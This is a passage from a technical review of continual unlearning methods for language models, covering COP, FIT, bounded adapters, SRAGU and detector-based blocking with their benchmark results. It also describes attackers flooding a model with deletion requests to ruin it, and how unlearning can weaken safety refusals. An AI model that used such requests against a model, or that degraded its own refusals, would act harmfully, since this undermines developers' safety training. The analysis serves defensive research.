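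The gap was much larger when the questions were reworded. Choi and colleagues had a language model judge answers to TOFU questions in their original and reworded forms. Before unlearning, the model answered 82.5% of the original questions and 50% of the reworded ones correctly. After unlearning with the retain limit, it answered 8.3% and 36.7% correctly, so unlearning removed about nine tenths of the correct answers to the original questions but only about a quarter of those to the reworded ones. SAUL did far better, with 1.5% correct on the reworded questions, but its average overlap with the deleted answers still rose from 0.02 to 0.13 and varied greatly between runs.

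Meeting PTP-U's thresholds doesn't determine the WMDP score either. Chen and colleagues varied the target for each first-stage edit from 0.05 to 1.00 while keeping the thresholds fixed. WMDP accuracy ranged from 40.7% with the smallest target to 25.9% with the largest. The procedure is meant to continue until every threshold is met, so the same thresholds probably allowed very different amounts of residual competence. A developer with a 30% ceiling on WMDP accuracy still has to test the model on separate questions, with a confidence bound for sampling error.

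Repeated unlearning poses a further problem for PTP-U, which Chen and colleagues tested only on single deletions. Its second stage pulls the outputs towards the original model, which still contains everything that earlier rounds removed. If round 2 enforces thresholds only for its own forget set, nothing prevents this stage from restoring the facts removed in round 1, just as nothing protected against the return of hazardous knowledge in the version without thresholds. The developer could use the previous release as the target instead, but that release includes the damage from earlier rounds, so the second stage would never repair it. Keeping the original model as the target requires thresholds on earlier forget sets too, and therefore some record of those sets.

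Each round then adds constraints, and eventually no model may satisfy them all. In the one-number example, suppose a retained ability also requires θ to be at most 0.4. With a multiplier for each constraint, θ settles at 0.45, which violates both constraints, and both multipliers keep growing by 0.025 per update. A multiplier that keeps growing is therefore a useful warning that the developer can see during training, without extra test questions.

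## Keeping earlier deletions in place: Continual Orthogonal Projection

Belieni and colleagues propose Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP) to keep every earlier deletion within limits without storing the earlier forget sets, which a developer may have a duty to erase. COP instead stores a list of directions for each layer of the network and prevents later updates from changing how the layer responds along them. It works with any method that takes gradient steps, such as gradient ascent or NPO, and doesn't change the method's loss.

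### A limit in both directions

Let Lᵢ be the unlearning loss for forget set i, which is low when the model has forgotten the set. For gradient ascent, this is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed. Under the tolerance rule from the first section, with θᵢ for the weights at the end of round i, the problem in round k is to

minimise Lₖ(θ) + λR(θ), subject to |Lᵢ(θ) − Lᵢ(θᵢ)| ≤ εᵢ for every i < k,

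where R is the retain loss and λ its weight.

A rise in Lᵢ means that deleted material is coming back, and a fall means that the old deletion is going further and reducing utility. If L₁ was −3 at the end of round 1 and ε₁ is 0.2, every later release has to keep L₁ between −3.2 and −2.8. An upper limit alone would also allow −30, which a model that outputs nonsense could reach.

The limit makes sense only if L₁ remains the same function. NPO's loss depends on a frozen copy of the model, so the limit on set 1 must use the copy from round 1, even if later rounds use newer ones.

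### From the limit to a projection

Without set 1, the developer cannot calculate L₁. But a small weight change Δθ changes Lᵢ by about gᵢ·Δθ, where gᵢ is the gradient of Lᵢ. If earlier updates have already shifted the loss by aᵢ, the next one stays within the limit when

−εᵢ − aᵢ ≤ gᵢ·Δθ ≤ εᵢ − aᵢ.

With ε = 0.2 and a = 0.15, the change may be anything from −0.35 to 0.05. COP aims for a change of zero, which is always acceptable if the loss was within its limit before. But if a has already reached 0.25, a change of zero leaves the loss over its limit.

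Computing gᵢ would also require the old data, but the structure of a linear layer offers a way around this. Such a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. For one token, the gradient of any loss with respect to W is δxᵀ, where δ measures how the loss responds to the layer's output. A weight change ΔW therefore changes Lᵢ by about the average of

δᵀ(ΔW x)

over the tokens of set i, added up over the layers. If ΔW x = 0 for every one of those inputs, the average is zero whatever the values of δ. The developer needs to know only which directions the inputs, or activations, occupied.

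*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) used the same fact to train image classifiers on new tasks without losing the ability to do old ones. Belieni and colleagues apply it to the activations of past forget sets.

Let the columns of V be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the stored directions. COP replaces the gradient G of each layer with

G − (GV)Vᵀ.

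For example, if a layer with two inputs and one output has a stored direction v = (0.6, 0.8) and a gradient (1, 2), the gradient's component along v is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2v leaves the projected gradient (−0.32, 0.24). Its dot product with v is −0.192 + 0.192 = 0, so a step along it doesn't change the layer's output for the input v. Its dot product with (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v, is −0.4, the same as the original gradient's, so the layer can still learn in that direction.

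COP also projects the gradient of the retain loss, because training on retained data could bring deleted material back. As a result, training on the retain loss can repair damage only along the free directions.

At the end of each round, the developer runs the new model on the current forget set and records the activations. COP subtracts the part of the activations that already lies within V. It then finds the fewest new directions that capture a chosen share of the remainder and adds them to V, up to a fixed cap. The experiments used shares between 90% and 99%. The developer can then discard the forget set and the activations. V is empty in round 1, so the first deletion runs as usual.

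V contains no text, but it is derived from the deleted data. Someone with both V and the model could check whether a text's activations lie unusually close to the stored directions, which might reveal that the text was in a forget set. Belieni and colleagues did not test this attack. If the deleted data is personal, a developer would need to know whether the attack works before treating V as harmless.

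### When the protection is exact

The derivation assumes small steps, and it also assumes that the old examples still produce the activations recorded in their own round. Belieni and colleagues prove that neither assumption is necessary under stricter conditions. If every layer input that example z produces at θᵢ lies within the stored directions, then

f(z; θₖ) = f(z; θᵢ) for every k ≥ i,

where f is the model's output. This holds for steps of any size. The proof follows z through the network. The first linear layer receives the same input as in round i, and no later update has changed its response to that input, so it produces the same output. The next layer therefore also receives the same input as before, and so on to the end.

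The theorem has three conditions, and the experiments relax all of them.

The projection has to apply to the actual weight change, but Belieni and colleagues projected the gradient and then passed it to AdamW, a standard optimizer that rescales each entry separately. AdamW's first step depends almost entirely on the signs of the entries, so it would turn (−0.32, 0.24) into a multiple of (−1, 1), whose effect on v is 0.2 instead of 0. Without the projection, the step would be a multiple of (1, 1), with an effect of 1.4. In this example, the projection still removes most of the effect on v, but not all of it. AdamW also shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, regardless of V.

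Every weight that changes must also belong to a projected linear layer. In the experiments, training also changed some normalization weights and the embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens, so even the first layer could receive a different input from the one COP had recorded.

Finally, the guarantee requires V to contain the old activations completely. If the 40 question-answer pairs in a round have 3,000 tokens, each layer receives 3,000 activation vectors, which COP summarises in at most 256 directions, so V may not contain them fully. The guarantee covers reworded questions only if their activations also lie within V.

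The resulting errors can add up over the rounds. A developer could measure some of them without old data by multiplying each layer's total weight change by V. The product should be zero, and a nonzero product shows how much the optimizer has changed the layer's response along the protected directions. This test would not detect errors from the embeddings or from activations that COP left out of V.

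### How many rounds fit

A layer with d inputs has only d perpendicular directions. If each round adds at most r_max of them, the number stored after k rounds is at most

min(d, k × r_max).

With 2,048 inputs and a cap of 256, the protected directions can fill the layer's input space after eight rounds, or eight months of monthly releases. In the ninth round, the projection would then remove the whole gradient, so the layer could not change. A cap of 64 would last for at least 32 rounds and a cap of 16 for at least 128, but both protect the earlier deletions less completely.

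The basis may grow more slowly if new forget sets resemble old ones, but new deletions then have less effect. When the new activations lie entirely within V, the new deletion cannot change the layer, even if many free directions remain. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes the same restriction for a projection that protects retained data, where an update can act only on the part of a forget activation outside the protected directions. If V contains 90% of an activation's squared length, the part outside V has only about 32% of the activation's length. This matters if Alice asks for one set of facts to be removed in March and another in June, since text about the same person probably produces similar activations.

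A full layer would lead to much the same result as forward failure in image classifiers, but a developer could predict it by counting the stored directions. They would then have to either retrain or drop some old directions and lose the protection those directions provide.

Belieni and colleagues tried caps of 16, 64 and 256 over five rounds. Utility rose with the cap for all four updates they tested, and the deletions worked about equally well. But the fifth round starts with at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 stored directions, half the number available in a layer with 2,048 inputs, so the test ended before space could run out. A different gradient projection method helped image generators over twelve deletions but failed completely over 100, so the five-round results may not hold over longer sequences.

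### Results for invented authors

The main experiment is the TOFU series from the first section. Every update included a retain loss. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that does not need a frozen copy of the model. The table shows results for the one-billion-weight model after round 5.

| Update | Utility | Utility with COP | Exact memorization | Exact memorization with COP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | – | 0.97 | – |
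| Gradient ascent | 0.159 | 0.461 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| NPO | 0.496 | 0.532 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| SimNPO | 0.463 | 0.517 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Refusals | 0.037 | 0.465 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

COP preserved more utility in every case, and its benefit was by far the largest for the two updates that otherwise ruined the model. On a model with three billion weights, gradient ascent reduced utility from 0.667 to 0.224 without COP and to 0.566 with it. ALKN had preserved most utility in its developers' tests, but here utility fell to 0.004 on the smaller model.

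Not all of these differences come from the projection, because Belieni and colleagues tuned each version separately. COP has nothing to project in round 1, so two versions with the same settings should give nearly the same result there. For gradient ascent, the two utilities were close, at 0.524 and 0.526. For refusals, the version without COP had a utility of 0.562 and an overlap with the deleted answers of 0.08, while the version with COP had 0.499 and 0.29, so the settings must have differed. The larger model gives a cleaner comparison for refusals, because both versions had a utility of about 0.63 after round 1. Utility ended at 0.056 without COP and 0.477 with it.

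Belieni and colleagues also tuned their settings using information that a developer would lack. They chose settings based on results after the final round, partly by comparison with a retrained reference. A developer has to choose the learning rate in round 1, without knowing what the later requests will be.

It is also unclear why the projection helps. The deleted and retained authors appear in similar sentences, so V probably protects much retained knowledge along with the earlier deletions. Or perhaps any restriction on the updates would reduce the damage. A control that projected away the same number of random directions could distinguish between these explanations.

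### How much of the deleted text remains

After five rounds of gradient ascent, exact memorization was 0.30 without COP and 0.63 with it. With COP, it had fallen only from 0.71 after round 1. Much of the further drop without COP was probably damage rather than forgetting, because the model was close to broken, as it was after refusal training. A developer who reported 0.30 as a successful deletion would therefore have been misled.

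Even so, 0.63 is high. For a typical 40-word answer, the model would predict about 25 words correctly if it saw the right preceding words each time, compared with 39 before unlearning. It does much worse when it has to complete the answer on its own. Extraction strength is one minus the share of an answer that someone has to supply before the model completes the rest word for word. It fell from 0.73 in the original model to 0.07 with gradient ascent and COP. For the same 40-word answer, a user would now have to supply about 37 words to get the last three, whereas before unlearning about 11 words were enough to get the remaining 29.

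Extraction strength and exact memorization ranked first and second among the twelve measures that *OpenUnlearning* (2025) compared. It rated each measure by how well it separated 30 models that had learned a set of facts from 30 that had not, and by how reliable it remained after models were trained further or stored at lower precision.

Some of the 0.63 must be ordinary guessing, because many words in an answer follow from grammar or from the question. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a model trained without the deleted TOFU authors still often answered questions about them correctly, including some questions whose answers seemed hard to infer. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) reports that a one-billion-weight model retrained without the same 5% of the authors had an overlap of 0.39 with the answers about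 them. Gradient ascent alone ended at 0.17, and gradient ascent with COP at 0.34. By this measure, COP met a relative ceiling and came much closer to retraining than gradient ascent alone did.

Belieni and colleagues used a retrained reference model for tuning but do not report its exact memorization score. Without that score, readers cannot tell how much of the 0.63 is memory rather than guessing, or whether 0.63 would meet a relative ceiling.

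As with the robot arm, if a model forgets far more than a retrained model would, people may be able to tell that it was edited. *OpenUnlearning* scored gradient ascent with a retain loss at 0.97 for forgetting, compared with 0.31 for a retrained model. The method's privacy score, which measures how closely the edited model's behaviour on the deleted data matches the retrained model's, was only 0.003 out of 1. These results support setting a lower limit on Lᵢ as well as an upper one.

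The experiments do not show whether COP met the limits it started from, because Belieni and colleagues set no values for εᵢ and report forget scores averaged over all sets deleted so far, not the loss on each set. In the one-billion-weight runs without COP, average exact memorization never rose from one round to the next, so the main problem there was excessive forgetting. The experiments therefore leave largely untested how well COP prevents deleted material from returning.

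### Results for real people

Belieni and colleagues also tested COP on RWKU, a set of questions about 200 famous people whom the model had learned about in its original training. They deleted information about 20 of these people in five rounds of four and used the questions about the other 180 as the retain set. The model had three billion weights.

| Update | Utility | Utility with COP | Exact memorization | Exact memorization with COP |
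|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.497 | – | 0.66 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.366 | 0.485 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| NPO | 0.603 | 0.605 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| SimNPO | 0.620 | 0.720 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Refusals | 0.559 | 0.569 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Most of the utility scores are higher than the original model's because the utility test includes the retain questions, which the model had just trained on. The scores may therefore not reveal a loss of other abilities.

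For gradient ascent without COP, utility was 0.004 after round 4 and then partly recovered, so the final figure understates how badly an earlier release failed. With COP, utility never fell below 0.485. For NPO, COP seems to have improved forgetting without reducing utility. But after round 1, before there was anything to project, overlap was already 0.04 with COP and 0.28 without it. Different settings must explain at least that part of the difference.

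All these results come from a single random seed, five rounds and models of at most three billion weights. The forget scores use the same questions as the unlearning, and Belieni and colleagues ran no relearning or extraction attacks. They warn against treating COP as certified deletion or as sufficient for legal compliance. The projection restricts only the updates it is applied to, so if a developer fine-tunes the model for another purpose between rounds without it, those updates can change the protected responses freely.

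### Storing gradients instead

*Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual LLM Unlearning* presents a closely related method, Orthogonal Negative Preference Optimization (ONPO). ONPO stores gradients from earlier requests and removes the part of each new update that lies along them. On TOFU, it balanced forgetting and utility better than gradient ascent or NPO.

Gradients take far more memory than activation directions. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, one gradient has about 4.2 million entries, while 256 activation directions have about 0.5 million. Even a full COP basis would be no larger than a single gradient.

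On the other hand, a stored gradient blocks only one direction in the model's weight space, so ONPO should leave far more room for later deletions, but its protection is narrower. An update perpendicular to the gradient leaves the average loss on an old forget set unchanged to a first approximation, but it could raise the loss on one fact by 0.5 and lower it on another by the same amount, and the first fact would partly return. COP's condition applies to each protected example separately and to any loss.

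Stored gradients also go out of date as the weights move. Saha and colleagues point out that an earlier method of this kind therefore relied on small learning rates, which made long series difficult. A developer with many small requests might still prefer ONPO for the space it leaves, but would have to track how far the weights had moved since each gradient was stored.

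## Three hundred requests to one language model: how far the weights may move

COP controls the direction of an update but not its length, so a long series of updates can still move the weights too far. An update can also be too small to last. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *FIT* that repeated unlearning fails at both extremes, and they designed a method of the same name to stay between them.

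### Why drift may need a lower limit

At the upper end of the range, Xu and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, one request at a time. The model began to break down after about 25 requests.

The lower end depends on what happens to a model after its release. People often quantize a model to save memory, storing each weight at lower precision. Using four bits per weight allows only 16 values. In one example, a weight is 2.301235 in the original model and 2.412567 after unlearning, but both become 2.2858 when stored in four bits, so the unlearning has no effect on that weight.

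Suppose the 16 values are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, about 0.133 apart. If unlearning shifts a weight by 0.01, its rounded value changes in about 7.5% of cases. Most of the quantized weights would then be the same as before unlearning. A little further training could also reverse such a small change.

However, a minimum for total drift would not solve this. An update of length 1 changes each weight by 0.001 if it is spread evenly over a million weights, but by 0.01 if it is spread over 10,000. The second is more likely to survive rounding, although the drift is the same. A random change could also meet any minimum without deleting anything. Low drift is a reason for suspicion, but a developer still has to quantize the model and test it again. Xu and colleagues give no number for either end of the range.

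### Filtering, gentler updates and frozen layers

The first of FIT's three parts is a filter for repeated material. Unlearning ten nearly identical texts pushes the weights about ten times as far in one direction as unlearning one, and also suppresses ordinary words the texts share. FIT splits each request into chunks and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Chunks unlike anything in earlier requests go straight to unlearning.

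Similar chunks get a second test, because "My name is Alice" resembles "My name is Bob" but contains a different name. FIT computes the model's loss on the request with and without the chunk. If the losses differ by more than a threshold, FIT also keeps the chunk for unlearning. Otherwise, FIT discards it.

This test can miss sensitive text. If the loss on an address equals the average loss on the rest of the request, leaving the address out doesn't change the average. Removing a single chunk also changes the average less in a long request. Among 50 equally long chunks with an average loss of 1, removing one with a loss of 3 changes the average by only about 0.04. The filter also needs embeddings of all earlier requests, so the developer has to keep data derived from text that people asked to erase.

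The second part chooses the type of update. FIT computes an importance score, which is the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the request's embedding z inside the model. If z changes by δ, the loss changes by at most

importance × |δ| + ½β|δ|²,

where β limits how quickly the gradient can change. This describes sensitivity to changes in the input, so it doesn't limit weight drift or residual competence.

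Requests with low scores trigger training on random labels, the most aggressive update. Those with medium scores trigger NPO, and those with high scores trigger NPO with a penalty for output drift on retained data. Xu and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the model relies heavily on the text, and they accept that slightly more of it may remain. On that interpretation, the text the model relies on most gets the gentlest deletion. But some text that the model has memorised very well may get a low score, because the gradient almost vanishes when the model predicts every word with near certainty. That text would then get an aggressive update.

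The third part selects which layers to update. FIT sets the weights of one layer to zero, measures how much the loss on the request changes, and restores the layer. After doing this for every layer, it updates only the top K% and freezes the rest. In tests on models with 32 layers, updating eight gave the best balance between utility and resistance to recovery.

Only the layer selection sets a hard limit on drift, since frozen layers cannot move in that round. The selected layers can still move any distance. If an update would otherwise change all 32 layers equally, freezing 24 of them halves its length, because √(8/32) = 0.5. Drift can also build up in the same layers over many rounds, because FIT repeatedly selected a small group of six to nine. The filter and the importance score usually reduce drift without bounding it.

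### Six hundred invented texts

Xu and colleagues tested FIT on PCH, their own benchmark of personal information, copyrighted material and harmful content. They used GPT-4o to generate 200 texts of each kind and randomly assigned each text to the forget set or the retain set. The personal texts are profiles of invented people, and the copyrighted ones imitate research papers and computer code. Each text comes with a question that only someone who knows the text could answer, such as "What street does Liam Hawthorne live on?"

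The harmful texts include hate speech, misinformation and conspiracy theories. These are very different from the hazardous knowledge in WMDP, so removing an invented rumour is weak evidence that a method could remove the ability to make a pathogen. Xu and colleagues also report only combined scores for the three kinds of text, so a good average could hide a poor result on harmful content.

Forget Degree measures how closely the model matches a retrained reference on the forget set. It starts from three scores: the probability of the correct answer, the overlap between the model's reply and that answer, and the share of tokens predicted correctly. F is the cube root of their product, and F₀ is the same figure for the reference. Then

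Forget Degree = max(0, 1 − |F/F₀ − 1|).

Retain Utility uses the same formula on the retain set. If F₀ is 0.4, Forget Degree is 0.75 when F is either 0.5 or 0.3. A ruined model with F = 0 scores zero, so collapse isn't counted as successful forgetting. But a developer can't tell from the score whether the model remembers too much or too little, and also needs the ratio F/F₀ to check a relative ceiling.

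Multiplying the scores can also hide what a model has retained. Suppose the reference scores 0.4 on all three measures. A model with a probability of 0.7, an overlap of 0.1 and a token accuracy of 0.9 has F = 0.398 and a Forget Degree of 0.995. This model has mostly stopped giving the answers but still predicts nearly all their tokens, much like the refusal-trained models in the first section.

### Results after 300 requests

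The experiments covered five models with up to 14 billion weights. The table shows three of them after 300 requests. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics, and ALKN is the adaptive method that preserved utility well over five rounds in its developers' tests. The reference models were trained only on the retain texts.

| Model | Method | Forget Degree | Retain Utility | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
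| Llama-2-7B | Reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 47.3 | 27.3 |
| | Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.03 | 27.0 | 0.0 |
| | ALKN | 0.76 | 0.73 | 45.3 | 24.8 |
| | FIT | 0.94 | 0.98 | 47.0 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 67.0 | 76.4 |
| | Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 23.0 | 0.0 |
| | ALKN | 0.71 | 0.70 | 58.0 | 60.6 |
| | FIT | 0.82 | 0.78 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Yi-6B | Reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 64.0 | 38.4 |
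| | Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 27.0 | 0.0 |
| | ALKN | 0.76 | 0.74 | 58.5 | 32.1 |
| | FIT | 0.91 | 0.82 | 63.5 | 37.6 |

After gradient ascent, all three models scored no better than guessing on MMLU and solved no mathematics problems. FIT did much better, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct still scored 11 points below its reference on GSM8K. Its MMLU score was less than one point lower, so a developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed most of the damage. The model's Forget Degree also fell from 0.92 after 60 requests to 0.82 after 300. FIT's scores on Llama-2-7B did not decline in this way.

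Xu and colleagues also removed each part of FIT in turn. Forgetting and utility fell earliest and most sharply without the choice between update types. Removing the filter caused a slower decline, and updating all layers caused moderate losses. Restricting which layers are updated, the only part that puts a hard limit on drift, therefore seems to contribute less than the choice of update type.

The recovery tests included fine-tuning unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B on retained texts, unrelated texts or both. Forget Degree fell for every method, though FIT held up best. Storing the weights in four bits caused a large drop for most other methods, while FIT's score stayed high. None of the fine-tuning used forget data, so the tests do not cover an attacker who has some of it, such as someone with a copy of a deleted book. They also don't isolate the effect of drift, because the methods differ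 in many other ways. A better test of the lower limit would apply one method with updates of several lengths and then quantize each model.

### Requests sent to cause damage

An attacker could also try to ruin a model with deletion requests. Xu and colleagues describe one who poses as an ordinary user and submits many requests in a short time, forcing repeated updates. With plain gradient ascent, about 25 requests might be enough to ruin the model. FIT's experiments over 300 requests did not include requests chosen to do as much damage as possible, so they don't show how well it would withstand such an attack.

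The filter should help against repeated copies of one text, but an attacker can write different texts. A fixed limit on the total change in the weights would protect the model, but an attacker could use up that limit and force the developer to either retrain the model or postpone genuine requests. Processing requests in batches and limiting how many one person can submit would make this attack harder.

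### Why gradient ascent does not stop

A more direct way to control drift is to limit the weight changes themselves. Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, explain why gradient ascent in particular needs such a limit. They study cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, which is the negative log-probability from the first section. A model first gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities p. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is

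p − e,

where e has a 1 for the correct word and a 0 for every other word.

As in the logistic example from the section on image classifiers, the updates get larger as the model becomes less confident in the correct word. With two possible words, the gradient's length is about 0.014 when the correct word has a probability of 99%, and it approaches √2, or about 1.41, as gradient ascent drives that probability towards zero.

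Garg and colleagues prove that if the loss grows without limit, the logits must do so too. The logits come from multiplying the final layer's weights by its inputs, so either the weights or the inputs must grow without limit. If the inputs do, the gradients for those weights become arbitrarily large at some steps. The theorem covers gradient ascent alone and doesn't prove that the loss will keep growing when a retain loss opposes it. But in an experiment with a retain loss, gradient lengths reached about 100,000 within 1,000 steps.

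### Bounded adapters

Garg and colleagues' remedy uses an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the original weights W₀ stay fixed. In the common version, called LoRA, a layer's weights become W₀ + ABᵀ, where A and B are narrow matrices. Garg and colleagues replace ABᵀ with φ(ABᵀ), where φ applies either tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, or a sine function to each entry separately.

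Because φ never exceeds 1 in size, no weight can move more than 1 from its original value. For a layer with d × k weights, the distance from W₀ is therefore at most

√(dk),

no matter how long training lasts. This is a true upper limit, but a very loose one. For a layer of 2,048 by 8,192 weights it is 4,096, and individual weights in such layers are typically only a few hundredths. Multiplying φ by 0.001 would reduce the limit to about 4.1. The bound also covers only the feedforward layers, where the growth was worst, so any other layers that training changes have no limit.

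The limit applies to how far the weights end up from where they started, not to their total movement, because they can move back and forth within it. It holds for the whole series of requests if the developer keeps training the same adapter. If they instead merge the adapter into the model after each round and start a new one, the weights can end up as much as 20 times as far away after 20 rounds.

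Garg and colleagues tested single deletions. On TOFU, forget quality is the p-value from a test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. A value near 1 means the test detected almost no difference. When they deleted 10% of the authors from Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion weights, forget quality was 0.94 with the sine adapter, 0.34 with tanh and practically zero with an ordinary adapter. The sine adapter kept the original utility of 0.52, while the ordinary adapter reduced it to 0.28.

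Bounding the forget loss can work almost as well as bounding the weights. An ordinary adapter reached a forget quality of 0.79, with the same utility of 0.52, when it used the kind of forget loss that Entesari and colleagues chose, which has a minimum. The large difference between sine and tanh suggests that bounding the weights explains only part of the improvement. Some of the rest may come from the sine wave letting the adapter make more complex changes.

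A bound on the weights doesn't prevent excessive forgetting either. On a test with news articles, the sine adapter lowered the score for knowledge of the deleted articles from 63.9 to 5.2, while a retrained model scored 33.1. The score for the retained articles fell from 55.2 to 42.1.

### A step size for each layer

*Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues, 2026) presents SRAGU, a method meant to keep updates small in layers that might break easily. SRAGU scores each weight's sensitivity by its average squared gradient over the forget set, then multiplies the score by ν, a number between 0 and 1 set for the weight's layer.

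To compute ν, SRAGU looks at the largest eigenvalues of the layer's matrix WᵀW, which measure how strongly the layer stretches inputs in different directions. It fits a curve of the form λ^(−ξ) to their distribution. An exponent ξ between 2 and 4 counts as a sign of a stable layer:

ν = σ(d₁(4 − ξ)) · σ(d₂(ξ − 2)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The developer chooses d₁ and d₂. If both are 2, ν is 0.78 for a layer with ξ = 3 and 0.12 for a layer with ξ = 5.

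If g is the layer's gradient and α is the step size, the layer's drift in one step is at most roughly αν|g|. Over T steps, its distance from the starting weights is at most roughly

αν(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_T|).

With α = 0.01 and 300 gradients of length 1, the limits are about 2.3 for the first layer and 0.36 for the second. Partohaghighi and colleagues call these bounds informal. The bounds grow with each step, so they set a fixed limit only if the developer also restricts the gradient lengths and the number of steps.

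The bounds also leave out the last stage of the calculation, which divides all sensitivities by the largest one. Suppose a weight in the ν = 0.12 layer is ten times as sensitive as the most sensitive weight in the ν = 0.78 layer. Multiplied by ν, its score is still the largest, at 1.2 compared with 0.78, so it gets the full step size even though its layer looks fragile. The reliable version of the bound omits ν, so it gives fragile layers no extra protection.

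SRAGU also sets a tolerance for how far the weights may move from where they were when unlearning began. As printed, the algorithm stops when the distance is below this tolerance, which could end it after the first pass through the forget set. The inequality is probably reversed by mistake. The printed update also lowers the ordinary loss on the forget set, which would strengthen the model's memory of that data. With both corrected, the stopping rule would limit drift directly, but only within one round of unlearning.

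### When unlearning weakens refusals

Even small weight changes can do harm if they undo safety training, which teaches a model to refuse certain requests. Sweeney (2026), in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, analyses how an unlearning step affects the safety loss L, which is low when the model refuses as it should. For a step of size α in direction d,

L(θ + αd) − L(θ) = α∇L·d + ½α²dᵀHd + a remainder of order α³|d|³,

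where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. After successful safety training, the gradient ∇L is close to zero, so the first term is small. If the loss curves upwards along d, the second term is positive, and the step raises the safety loss.

For example, if the curvature is 2 in every direction and the gradient starts at zero, a step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01. Twenty such steps raise it by 0.2 if they are at right angles to each other, but by 4 if they all go in the same direction, because the increase is proportional to the square of the distance from the starting point. Repeated deletions that move the weights in similar directions could therefore do far more harm than the first one suggests.

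Sweeney also proves a lower bound on the increase over many steps if the safety gradient stays small and the curvature positive. In the example with steps in the same direction, the gradient already has a length of 0.2 after the first step, so the bound soon becomes uninformative even though the loss is rising faster.

The formula predicts the direction of the change under these conditions, not its size. An unlearning step can avoid the directions in which the safety loss curves upwards, so the formula doesn't show that every unlearning method weakens refusals. It also doesn't predict how many refusals disappear. A model whose probability of refusing falls from 99.9% to 99% has a higher safety loss but still almost always refuses.

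Small language models learned 64 invented secrets and were then trained to refuse questions about the projects those secrets belonged to. Sweeney removed the secrets and measured the refusal margin, the log-probability of refusing minus that of complying. A closure score of 0 means unlearning left the margin unchanged, and 1 means the margin matches that of a model that had the same safety training but never learned the secrets. Negative scores mean the model became less inclined to refuse.

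| Method, 1.5-billion-weight model | Average closure over five trials |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain losses | −43.4 |
| NPO | −1.33 |
| RMU | About 0 |

RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representation of the forget text, preserved the refusals but left the secrets easy to identify. Gradient ascent removed the secrets but greatly weakened the refusals. In a smaller model, its closure ranged from −15 to −33 across six settings, one of which weighted general safety data twice as heavily as forgetting. That data did not include the project-specific refusals that the test measured, so more suitable retain data might have helped.

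The size of these scores is hard to interpret because closure divides by the difference between two margins. If the margin was 5 before unlearning and 5.1 in the reference, a closure of −43 would mean a margin of 0.7 after unlearning. Refusal would have become much less likely, but still about twice as likely as compliance. Developers therefore need to count actual refusals after each round, including those on subjects unrelated to the deletion.

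Sweeney proposes a gentler edit that subtracts the weight change that taught the secrets, along with an estimate of how later safety training altered that change. The estimate requires one extra run of the safety training. In three small models, this edit improved closure by an average of 0.33 to 0.44 over subtracting the original change alone, and it did better in all 60 trials. The secrets were about equally hard to identify after either edit. The method needs copies of the model saved before and after it learned the secrets, so it suits material added in a separate training stage. Sweeney has not tested it with several separate deletions or repeated safety training, both of which are likely in a model used for years.

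## Blocking forgotten topics without changing the weights

A developer can also keep drift at zero by leaving the original weights unchanged. Separate software then recognises questions about deleted material and blocks or alters the answers. Because weight changes no longer accumulate, they cannot ruin the model or weaken its refusals. The developer instead has to bound how often the software misses such a question and how often it blocks a harmless one.

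### O3: an adapter behind a detector

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, freeze the base model and train a single adapter to give refusals or random answers to the forget questions. They call the system O3. Each round continues from the adapter's last version and adds a penalty,

0.1 × |A′ᵀA|²,

where A′ is one of the adapter's two matrices after the last round and A is the same matrix now. The penalty is zero when every column of A is at right angles to every column of A′. The adapter itself still drifts, so later rounds can affect earlier deletions. In a test of sorting users' messages by purpose, the penalty mainly protected utility. After three rounds, accuracy on the retained categories was 97.0% with it and 21.8% without it, while forgetting was about the same.

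Each round also adds a detector, a small language model trained on 80% of that round's forget set. The detector compares a new question with the forget questions at every layer, and O3 converts the result into a weight w between 0 and 1. If the detectors from three rounds give 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, O3 uses the highest, and each adapted layer computes

W₀x + 0.7 × ABᵀx.

A question unrelated to the forget sets should get a w near 0, but the printed formula never gives less than 0.5. Either the software uses a different formula, or every user gets at least half of the adapter's effect.

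### CURaTE: stored requests

*CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026) uses no adapter. Before release, it trains an embedding model on 18,000 pairs of sentences. A third of the pairs are paraphrases. The rest look alike but have different answers, as "Where was Alice born?" and "When was Alice born?" would. Training moves the embeddings of paraphrases together and those of look-alikes apart. When Bae and colleagues replaced the look-alikes with random questions, the share of refusals that were justified fell from 90% to 58%.

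CURaTE stores an embedding of each deletion request. This took 0.04 seconds per round, compared with more than five minutes for O3. When a user asks a question, CURaTE computes the cosine similarity between the question's embedding and every stored one. If the highest similarity reaches a threshold δ, the user gets a refusal such as "I don't know". Otherwise, the unchanged model answers.

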